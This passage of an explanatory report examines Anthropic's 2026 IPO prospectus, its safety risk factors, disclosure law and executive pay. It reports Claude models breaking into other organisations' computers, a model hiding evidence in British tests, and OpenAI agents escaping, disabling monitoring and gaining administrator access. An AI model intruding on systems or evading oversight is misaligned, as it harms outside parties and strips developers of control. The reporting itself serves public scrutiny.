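Anthropic also cites safety as a point in its favor. It states on the cover that its corporate structure is "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". According to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), the company presented the IPO as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The company presumably reasons that a careful developer needs a lot of money to stay at the front of the industry, where it can influence other developers.

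Amodei had made the commercial argument more directly in a September essay. According to EconoTimes's summary, he said that companies can pursue commercial success while competing on safety. This is plausible for a company that sells mainly to businesses. A bank that lets Claude work on its software has good reason to pay for a model that stays within its permissions. But by the same reasoning, the intrusions are worse for Anthropic than they would be for a competitor that had never marketed itself as cautious.

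Mills reports that Anthropic told investors in the risk factors that its success depended largely on developing the best frontier models, and that this could conflict with safety. It said capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching protections. Anthropic also warned that its directors' duty to consider people other than shareholders could reduce the value of the shares.

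Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the US government could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

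This dispute is about limits on how customers may use Claude, while the intrusions and the delay concern Anthropic's control over its own models. The prospectus covers both kinds of safety, but only the dispute over customer use had led the government to tell its agencies to stop using Claude.

### Does the prospectus play down the danger?

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also thought it was playing down how much it would pay for safety.

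Mowshowitz is right that the wording is too mild. From "Concerns have been raised", an investor learns that somebody is worried, but not how worried the company is. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe is far more alarming, and the news reports that mention it don't attribute it to the prospectus. Two reporters, Mills and Nolan, called the risk factors the wildest in history, but they were comparing them with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

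Much of the prospectus's restraint comes from the fact that a company can be liable for what it says there, so its lawyers prefer statements they can support. They can easily show that employees have raised concerns about extinction, but it would be very hard to show that the chance is 15%. The prospectus therefore reports other people's concerns. Seven weeks before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would handle it.

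SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, like Anthropic's, presents harm to other people as a risk to shareholders. It warns that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of SpaceX's Grok chatbot carry heightened risks, including explicit images made without consent, and then lists damage to the company's reputation, regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits. But SpaceX was describing features it had chosen to sell and could withdraw, while Anthropic was describing models that had done things nobody had authorised.

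Prospectus conventions explain the document's tone better than its omissions. A company can report its own published findings in a prospectus, and the September conclusion about biased reasoning and recklessness was at least as easy to support as the statement that the company had found no evidence of other goals.

Mowshowitz's complaint about costs is harder to judge. Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month and the tests it had suspended, and warned that there could be more delays and suspensions. That is fairly candid for a company about to ask for tens of billions of dollars. But it presented these costs as risks to shareholders, not as something it was determined to accept. Amodei sounded much more committed when he announced the six-week delay on 30 November, eleven days after trading began. Ortutay quotes him as saying that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to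 a higher standard of safety". The contrast gives Mowshowitz's complaint some support.

### The warning about AI-accelerated research

Before the share sale, Anthropic twice rewrote a risk factor about using Claude to speed up its own research. This use could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions.

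On 26 October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already happened and warned that it might soon meet its policy's threshold for accelerated progress. It also said it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold. On 10 November it dropped the sentence about current models and announced that it had met the threshold.

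For a week before the change of 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that something "may" happen when, by its own later account, it already had. Anthropic corrected this well before it sold any shares, but the first version shows that "could" or "may" in the other risk factors doesn't prove that the event hasn't happened yet.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July contains the threshold, which Zinner explains can be met in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the researchers'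 productivity is not enough, because progress also depends on factors such as computing power.

In a document dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. The announcement doesn't contradict this, because it relied on expectations about future models. Including expectations in the threshold is sensible, because benchmark results arrive only after the research behind them is finished, but it makes the threshold hard for an investor to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

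METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Since Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment before publication, it probably knew the conclusion when it added its warning on 2 November.

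Anthropic's scores on METR's main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The policy's threshold of two is well inside that range, so the measurements can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

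METR also made a rough guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the central estimate, that gives the pace with AI's contribution alone:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7 times the earlier pace

The policy doesn't require AI to produce the whole doubling, so a share of 80% would easily count as substantial. It is doubtful whether the overall speedup has reached a factor of two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. Both points support Anthropic's decision to look ahead.

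The finding applies to well-specified tasks, where a model's success is easy to check. Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) restated it as a claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is too broad, because nobody knows how well the result carries over to less clearly defined work.

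METR was more critical of what Anthropic had told the public in August. In the public version of its report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which Anthropic found it "plausible" that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

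METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Even so, Anthropic knew in August that it was close to the threshold and did not warn investors of this until the first amendment in November.

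Much of METR's evidence remains secret because Anthropic redacted information that it said could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic used as the basis for its announcement to investors. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

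A sceptic could read the whole passage as advertising. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first amendment, raises the possibility that a claim to be close to self-improving AI is partly a sales pitch. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that recursive self-improvement was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to competitors without it. Anthropic is therefore warning investors about something they are also paying for. The warning could still be true, and METR's estimate is decent outside evidence that the acceleration is real.

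Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to stopping. Under its policy, the company plans to record important development work more closely, use AI to check the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, do more security research and test alignment more systematically. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". According to IT之家, it had also written in the first amendment that it did not intend to let Claude design new frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and that it was considering changing the policy to keep humans in control of developing such models.

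## What must a company tell investors about incidents like these?

No US securities rule specifically requires a company to report that its AI model broke into someone else's computers, or that it started training a new model late. Anthropic's duties came from much older, more general rules, which require a prospectus to describe the important risks and not mislead buyers about important facts. Leaving out the intrusions would have risked breaking those rules, because Anthropic was also warning investors that AI systems might do such things. The delay probably mattered more to its finances than the intrusions did.

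### The risk-factor rule

The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what a company's filings must contain. Under Item 105, which covers risk factors, a company must discuss the "material factors" that make its shares a speculative or risky purchase. Before 2020, the rule required companies to discuss the "most significant factors". According to the National Law Review, the SEC changed the wording to focus companies on risks that reasonable investors would consider important, and expected shorter lists with fewer generic warnings.

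FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors* requires the company to write its risk factors section in plain English and put it near the front of the prospectus. The second half of the rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *17 CFR 229.105(b)*, requires a concise explanation of how each risk affects the company or its shares. Anthropic's section is 93 pages long, and any section longer than 15 pages must come with a summary of up to two pages.

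In February 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins and a senior colleague complained that risk factors under the rule had become too long and defensive. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that they suggested a standard set of baseline risks or some protection from liability. Neither idea changed what Anthropic had to do in October. The law firm Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, published in June 2026, listed Item 105 among the requirements that continued to apply.

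### Liability for a misleading registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled by the rest. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and usually don't have to show that they read the document. The company has very few defences. Its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they show that they investigated reasonably and believed the document was accurate.

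Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it became effective, normally the day the company sets the offering price. For Anthropic that was 18 November. The weak October warning about AI-accelerated research is unlikely to create liability under section 11, because Anthropic had corrected it by then.

The sums could be very large. Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83. If the price fell to $73 because of something the registration statement had hidden, the maximum claim would be:

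980 million × ($83 − $73) = $9.8 billion

The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the share price to fall. Buyers who sue must show that their shares came from the offering, a requirement the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). That gets much harder once employees and early investors start selling their older shares on the same exchange.

In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for predictions that come with proper warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Anthropic can still argue that its warnings were specific enough to stop a prediction from misleading anyone, but warnings about the future are not a defence for leaving out something that has already happened.

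### What counts as material

The test for whether an omitted fact is material comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders should have been told before voting on the sale of a company's assets. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, which covered anything a shareholder might consider important, because frightened companies would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The stricter test has evidently not prevented this, since one prospectus contains 93 pages of risk factors.

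*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to people buying and selling shares. Basic had publicly denied merger talks while they were going on, when nobody could know whether a merger would follow. The Court said that whether an uncertain event like this is material depends on both its probability and its likely size, so even an unlikely event can be material if it would be very large.

### When a risk has already happened

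A company can mislead investors with an accurate warning. "Our systems could suffer a breach" is always true, but a reader will take it to mean that the company doesn't know of a serious breach. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has let investors sue on this basis in two well-known cases.

Google discovered in March 2018 that a software bug had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of Google+, its social network, to outside developers. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described privacy failures only as a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that investors could plausibly call this misleading. It also rejected the argument that the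 bug no longer mattered because Google had fixed it. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its business. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook argued that the warning concerned harm to its business, and that no such harm had yet occurred. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that the statement could mislead even though nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court took Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands. The SEC had separately accused Facebook of presenting a known misuse of data as hypothetical, and Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle.

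In both appeals, the court decided only that the investors' claims could proceed, not that the company had broken the law. Both cases came under the general anti-fraud rule, which requires investors to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Section 11 has no such requirement, which makes it easier on investors.

Some courts elsewhere treat risk factors as statements about the future only, which favors companies. Some securities lawyers therefore recommend an opening paragraph saying that the section gives opinions about the future and that any past events in it are only examples. This probably wouldn't help much in California. If a disclaimer could cancel the implication that a breach hadn't happened, every company would add one and the two decisions would have little effect.

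### Were the intrusions material?

The intrusions themselves were certain by the time Anthropic filed. Only their consequences were uncertain, so *Basic*'s balancing applies to possible lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the incidents would eventually cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5% of revenue

Accountants often start with 5% as a rule of thumb for materiality, and this is a tenth of that. But the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, because a small amount can matter for other reasons.

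The intrusions could put off the business customers who let Claude into their systems, and they gave governments a reason to regulate Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that autonomous AI agents could expose it to claims for negligence and for failing to warn. The company added that the law hasn't settled whether an AI system counts as a product or a service, which could determine how much Anthropic is liable for.

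Anthropic can respond that the facts were already part of the total mix of information available to investors. It had published its own accounts of the incidents weeks or months earlier, so leaving them out of the prospectus would have hidden nothing from a professional investor. Ordinary buyers may have known less. Two days after the filing, Almazora wrongly told financial advisers that the test failures were "previously undisclosed". If a financial journalist could miss Anthropic's earlier accounts, many ordinary buyers could too.

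The intrusions were probably material, though the argument about public information is serious. In practice Anthropic had little choice but to disclose them. It had warned that AI systems could take harmful actions, and if it had left out that its own models already had, the filing would have looked very much like the Facebook case. Anthropic removed most of that risk by disclosing the four intrusions in the same document.

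Anthropic's remaining legal risk comes from what it may have left out. An investor could argue that it was misleading to say it had found no attempts to evade oversight without mentioning the September finding of recklessness and the British tests, in which Mythos 5 hid evidence. Anthropic could reply that the statement covers only the four intrusions and is accurate about them, and that the other findings were public. The British tests are the investor's stronger point, because one of the same models did roughly what the statement seems to rule out. If the full prospectus mentions those tests, the investor's argument mostly fails.

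### Was the training delay material?

The prospectus is the earliest known source for the training delay, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on earlier publicity if it had left the delay out.

Its possible financial effect is also larger. Mowshowitz put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. That is growth of about 13% a month. If a month's delay set all of that growth back by a month, revenue would be lower by:

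1 − (1 ÷ 1.13) ≈ 0.12, or about 12%

The real effect must be well below this upper limit, because much of the growth doesn't depend on when pre-training starts. But even half the limit would exceed the accountants' 5% threshold.

The case against materiality is that companies often reschedule internal projects. Anthropic doesn't seem to have promised a release date, and it hasn't said that any launch slipped. An investor who never knew the original schedule might not care about the change. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that the general anti-fraud rule doesn't cover pure silence, meaning an omission that doesn't make any of the company's statements misleading. Section 11 can cover silence, but only about a material fact that the rules required the company to disclose. Besides Item 105, the likely rule is Item 303, which requires companies to discuss known uncertainties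 that are reasonably likely to affect their results materially.

A court might or might not find that Anthropic had to disclose a one-month delay. Anthropic lost little by disclosing it, and doing so also supports its warning that similar pauses could hold back revenue, because readers know one has already happened.

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November could cause Anthropic more trouble. If it is the delay described in the prospectus, investors had been told the essentials before they bought. If it is a second delay, it matters when Anthropic decided on it, and Amodei said only that the decision was recent. If Anthropic had decided by 18 November, buyers could argue that the prospectus presented a further delay as only a possibility when the company had already planned one. Nobody is known to have made this claim.

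### The SEC's rules on cybersecurity incidents

A public company must report a material cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. Under Item 1.05 of the form, which the SEC adopted in 2023, the company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision. The US attorney general can allow a later filing if immediate disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

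These rules seem made for a hacking incident, but they are about companies that suffer one. Item 106 of Regulation S-K defines a cybersecurity incident in two parts:

1. An unauthorised event takes place on the company's information systems, or someone or something conducts it through them.
2. The event endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or of the information in them.

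The four intrusions arguably meet the first part, since Claude attacked from systems that Anthropic owned or used. They don't meet the second, because the systems and data they endangered belonged to other organisations. The definition covers any system a company "used", but applying that to the machines Claude broke into would stretch the word a long way. If one of the affected organisations had shares on a US exchange, it would itself have had to consider reporting the attack.

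A model that attacked its own developer could meet both parts of the rule. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. A listed company would have had to decide quickly whether such an event was material. Theft of Claude's weights would also clearly fall under the rule.

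Anthropic had no duty to file Form 8-K until its registration statement became effective in November, long after the intrusions. Item 106 requires companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees that work in their annual reports, but not in an S-1. Anthropic registered as a non-accelerated filer, the category with the most time to report, so its first annual report, for 2026, is due by 31 March 2027.

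If a Claude model breaks into another company's system now, Item 1.05 probably won't require a report. Anthropic will still have to update its risk factors in its next quarterly or annual report if the risk has materially changed. Nasdaq's rules partly fill the gap by requiring prompt disclosure of material news.

The SEC may soon ask for less detail. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has proposed simplifying the descriptions that Item 106 requires, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. But the agency has said its cyber unit will focus on fraudulent cybersecurity disclosure by public companies. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* describes a shift from technical breaches of the reporting rules to ordinary fraud cases. Under that approach, a misleading description of an incident would put Anthropic at greater risk than filing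 a form late.

### California's duty to report AI safety incidents

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

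The law covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

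The four intrusions probably fit none of these categories. Nobody is known to have been hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt to deceive it. Investors would want to know if someone stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, but even that theft would not fall into the first category unless it led to physical harm.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes an incident that comes closer to the threshold. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That could count as deceiving the developer, but to meet the threshold the incident would also have to show a greater risk of catastrophe.

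An intrusion can therefore be too minor to report to the state's emergency office under SB 53, and cost too little to matter to shareholders under the securities laws, but still be serious for the company whose users' data the model took. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, about the risks to people other than investors. SB 53 partly does this by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and forbidding materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But incident reports go to the state in confidence, and the public gets only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

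### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, two days before Anthropic set its share price, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state didn't need SB 53 to sue, because the cover of the complaint cites its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which long predate modern AI.

As part of the case, the California Attorney General's Office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

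OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and the rest of the state's suit alleges that these assurances were misleading. This is similar to the securities-law argument, except that the people allegedly misled are customers and the public rather than investors. No court has ruled on any of it. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

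That reply doesn't help Anthropic much, because it is one of those labs. It too had switched off safeguards, tested models in an environment that wasn't sealed, and gone months without noticing an intrusion. Its defense is stronger than OpenAI's in some ways. Its intrusions were far smaller, and it found them in its own records and published detailed accounts, whereas the state accuses OpenAI of withholding information from investigators. These differences would help Anthropic more against the charge of misleading the public than against the charge of running dangerous tests.

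The penalty for unfair competition is up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts. If it counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the practices, and wants a judge to order changes to them. Limits on how OpenAI can train and test models could cost it more than the penalty, because it is racing its competitors.

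### Suits and inquiries involving Anthropic

No investor is known to have sued Anthropic over its prospectus by early December 2026. The shares had been trading for only about two weeks, and they rose above the $83 offering price on the first day. Section 11 compensates buyers for losses measured from the offering price, so a suit makes little sense unless the shares fall below it.

Anthropic has disclosed one federal inquiry. Almazora reports that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent the company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information similar to a subpoena. It covers consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Product safety and security could include the intrusions, but the reported description doesn't mention them. The demand is not an accusation, and it doesn't concern what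 Anthropic told investors.

California has not publicly opened a case against Anthropic either. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and broader monitoring of whether the AI industry complies with state law. A lawsuit against OpenAI followed about seven weeks after that subpoena.

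The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Buyers also have time to sue under section 11. They must do so within a year of when they discovered the problem, or reasonably should have, and no later than three years after the offering, which for Anthropic means November 2029.

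## How much was Dario Amodei paid, and what does he own?

Anthropic reported paying Dario Amodei $17,958,298 for 2025, of which $654,167 was salary. Most of the rest was the estimated value of shares and options on the day he was awarded them. His stake in the company was worth far more, about $20 billion at the offering price. He has promised to give away 80% of the stake, but the promise is not legally binding.

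### What made up the $18 million

In *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, Dina (2026) checked the main figures against the filing. The amount for stock and options in the table is the total minus the other items.

| Component of 2025 pay | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 | 3.6% |
| Stock and option awards | $13,293,490 | 74.0% |
| Personal security | $2,745,874 | 15.3% |
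| Personal travel by private jet | $97,055 | 0.5% |
| Other benefits | $1,167,712 | 6.5% |
| Total | $17,958,298 | |

*Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) puts the stock and options at about $13 million. That matches the remainder and leaves little or no room for a cash bonus. Neither Gerut nor Dina says how much was stock and how much was options.

Security counts as pay because US rules generally treat guarding an executive's home and family as a personal benefit, even if the company has a business reason for it. Anthropic's board commissioned a study of the risks to Amodei and his sister Daniela in 2025 and decided that both needed protection because of their jobs. The threats have continued since. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) reports that a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office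 in April 2026 and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed.

Daniela Amodei's total pay for 2025 was $16.4 million, about $1.56 million less than her brother's. Her security cost $1.45 million less, and his flights account for nearly all of the remaining difference. So the $1.17 million of other benefits, which the press reports don't itemise, was probably about the same for both.

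In July 2026 Anthropic doubled both salaries to $1.4 million each. If the raise took effect on July 1, Amodei's 2026 salary will total about $1.05 million.

### Why the total is neither cash nor present value

Anthropic pays its founders in two kinds of award, stock options and restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. An RSU is a promise to hand over a share once certain conditions are met, usually that the person still works for the company on a set date. The award vests when those conditions are met.

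In the pay table of a US filing, a company must report what an award was worth on the day it was granted. For an RSU, that is roughly the value of one share. For an option, the company uses a formula based on the exercise price, how long the option lasts and how much the share price is likely to move. The full amount counts as pay for the year of the grant, even if the award takes four years to vest, and the company doesn't revise it when the share price changes.

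Suppose a company grants an executive a million options with an exercise price of $10, and values them at $5 each. It reports $5 million. If the shares later reach $83, the options are worth:

1 million × ($83 − $10) = $73 million

If the shares instead stay below $10 until the options expire, the executive gets nothing, and the reported pay is still $5 million.

Something like this happened with Amodei's 2025 awards, because Anthropic's value has risen enormously since it granted them. Gerut calculates that they would be worth about $330 million if the company were valued at $2 trillion, or about $118 a share. At the offering price of $83, the same awards would be worth about:

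$330 million × ($83 ÷ $118) ≈ $232 million

That is about 17 times the amount in the pay table. It is too high, because Gerut seems to value each option at the full share price without subtracting the exercise price.

The rule can also make pay look small. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, earned $720,250 in 2025, a small fraction of the Amodeis' packages. But Anthropic granted him options on 1.4 million shares when it hired him in 2024, so they don't count towards his 2025 pay.

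Amodei's 2026 pay will probably be far higher than $18 million. Anthropic granted him and his sister about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units (RSUs) each in February, and another 537,000 RSUs each in July. At $83 a share, each sibling's RSUs alone would be worth about $244 million. The RSUs vest quarterly over several years after the IPO, provided the Amodeis stay.

### Other technology chief executives

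In the October story that KSL reprinted, Reuters placed Amodei's pay in the middle of the range for heads of big technology companies. The chief executives of Oracle and Nvidia made more than he did, and those of Alphabet and Amazon made less. Elon Musk's pay at SpaceX before its own IPO was the lowest.

| Executive | Company | Reported pay for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clayton Magouyrk (co-chief executive) | Oracle | $627.5 million |
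| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $18.0 million |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet | $10.9 million |
| Andrew Jassy | Amazon | $2.1 million |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | $54,080 |

Average pay for chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was $22.8 million, excluding Elon Musk's very large award at Tesla. Courtney Yu of Equilar, which collects data on executive pay, told Reuters that Amodei's pay seemed low for a company valued at $2 trillion.

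The ranking isn't worth much because it mostly shows who received a large share award that year. Musk's $54,080 is the clearest example, since he is the richest person in the world. Pichai's $10.9 million included $8.8 million for security and evidently no big new award. Listed companies also publish a second measure, called "compensation actually paid", which includes changes in the value of unvested shares. By that measure, Pichai's pay was $213.9 million and Jassy's was $13.2 million. Reuters gives no equivalent for Amodei.

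Security costs also distort the comparison. Meta spent about $22.5 million protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family in 2025, according to Lin. That is more than Amodei's total reported pay.

### Equal pay for seven founders

Anthropic writes in the filing, "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation." The chief executive therefore gets the same salary and share awards as the founder who leads research into how the models work inside. Of the seven co-founders, the pay table lists only Dario and Daniela Amodei, because the other five are not classed as executive officers. But Gerut found that all seven hold 2,185,400 options they can already exercise and 639,500 RSUs due to vest by late November, so the other five almost certainly received the same awards.

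Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Gerut that such equality is unusual and that pay usually becomes less equal as it is tied to people's positions. At SpaceX, Musk received awards of 1.3 billion shares before the company went public, far more than anyone else there.

The founders' stakes are nearly equal too. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reproduces the ownership table, in which Tom Brown has the most shares, 244.2 million, and Sam McCandlish the fewest, 231.8 million. Amodei ranks sixth of the seven. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not among the seven, and Anthropic didn't disclose his stake.

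### What the stake is worth

Amodei had 240,637,980 shares on 30 September 2026. At the offering price, they were worth:

240,637,980 × $83 ≈ $19.97 billion

Rounding his holding to 240 million shares gives a value of $19.92 billion, so both $19.9 billion and $20 billion are fair descriptions. The share count includes 2,185,400 options, which he would have to pay to turn into shares. Without them, the total is still about $19.8 billion.

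The calculation also assumes that he sold nothing in the offering. In October Anthropic listed all seven founders as selling shareholders but left the number of shares blank, to be filled in before the sale. The Associated Press later valued 80% of the founders' combined stakes at $112 billion at the offering price, which matches their October holdings. So either the founders sold few or no shares, or the AP also used the October count.

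Press estimates of the stake range from about $14 billion to almost $30 billion, mainly because they use different share prices. Lichtenberg's $14.2 billion is based on $58.90 a share, the price in Anthropic's last private funding round, adjusted for a later ten-for-one share split. His higher figure of $28.4 billion is based on a $2 trillion valuation, which is more than Anthropic was worth at the offering price. Gerut's lower estimate of $21 billion is based on the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic got, but divides it among fewer shares than existed after the IPO, which gives a price of almost $89 a share.

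Some counts give Amodei 245 million shares, but that includes 4.6 million that he votes and doesn't own. Those belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money or shares for charity. Lichtenberg writes that Amodei "no longer owns" these shares, which suggests that he donated them, while Dina describes them as shares that other people give to the funds. Because these accounts conflict, the shares are poor evidence that he has started to keep his pledge.

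### The promise to give away 80%

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropy. Amodei's pledge is worth about $16 billion at the offering price and would leave him with about $4 billion. He set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, in which he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

The pledge is not binding. Anthropic told investors that the founders' pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They could give to charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A donor can't take back a gift to a donor-advised fund, but the fund doesn't have to pay out a set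 amount each year, so a founder could fulfil the pledge long before a working charity received the money.

The pledge has also become much more expensive to keep. When Fortune (2026) reported it in January, Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, so 80% was about $3 billion. Amodei's share of the pledge is now more than five times as large. Anthropic repeated the commitment in the S-1, after most of that increase, but nothing holds the founders to it except the damage to their reputations if they broke such a public promise.

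The founders would lose little influence by giving their shares away. Sataua reports that each can donate 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast. The pledges are separate from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company contributed 846.8 million of its own shares.

### What the money rewards

Amodei's salary can't have much effect on his decisions, because a one-cent rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $2.4 million to the value of his stake, more than his annual salary. His financial interest is almost entirely in the share price, and investors mostly reward growth.

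Suppose another training delay lowered the share price by 1%. On paper, Amodei would lose:

0.01 × $19.97 billion ≈ $200 million

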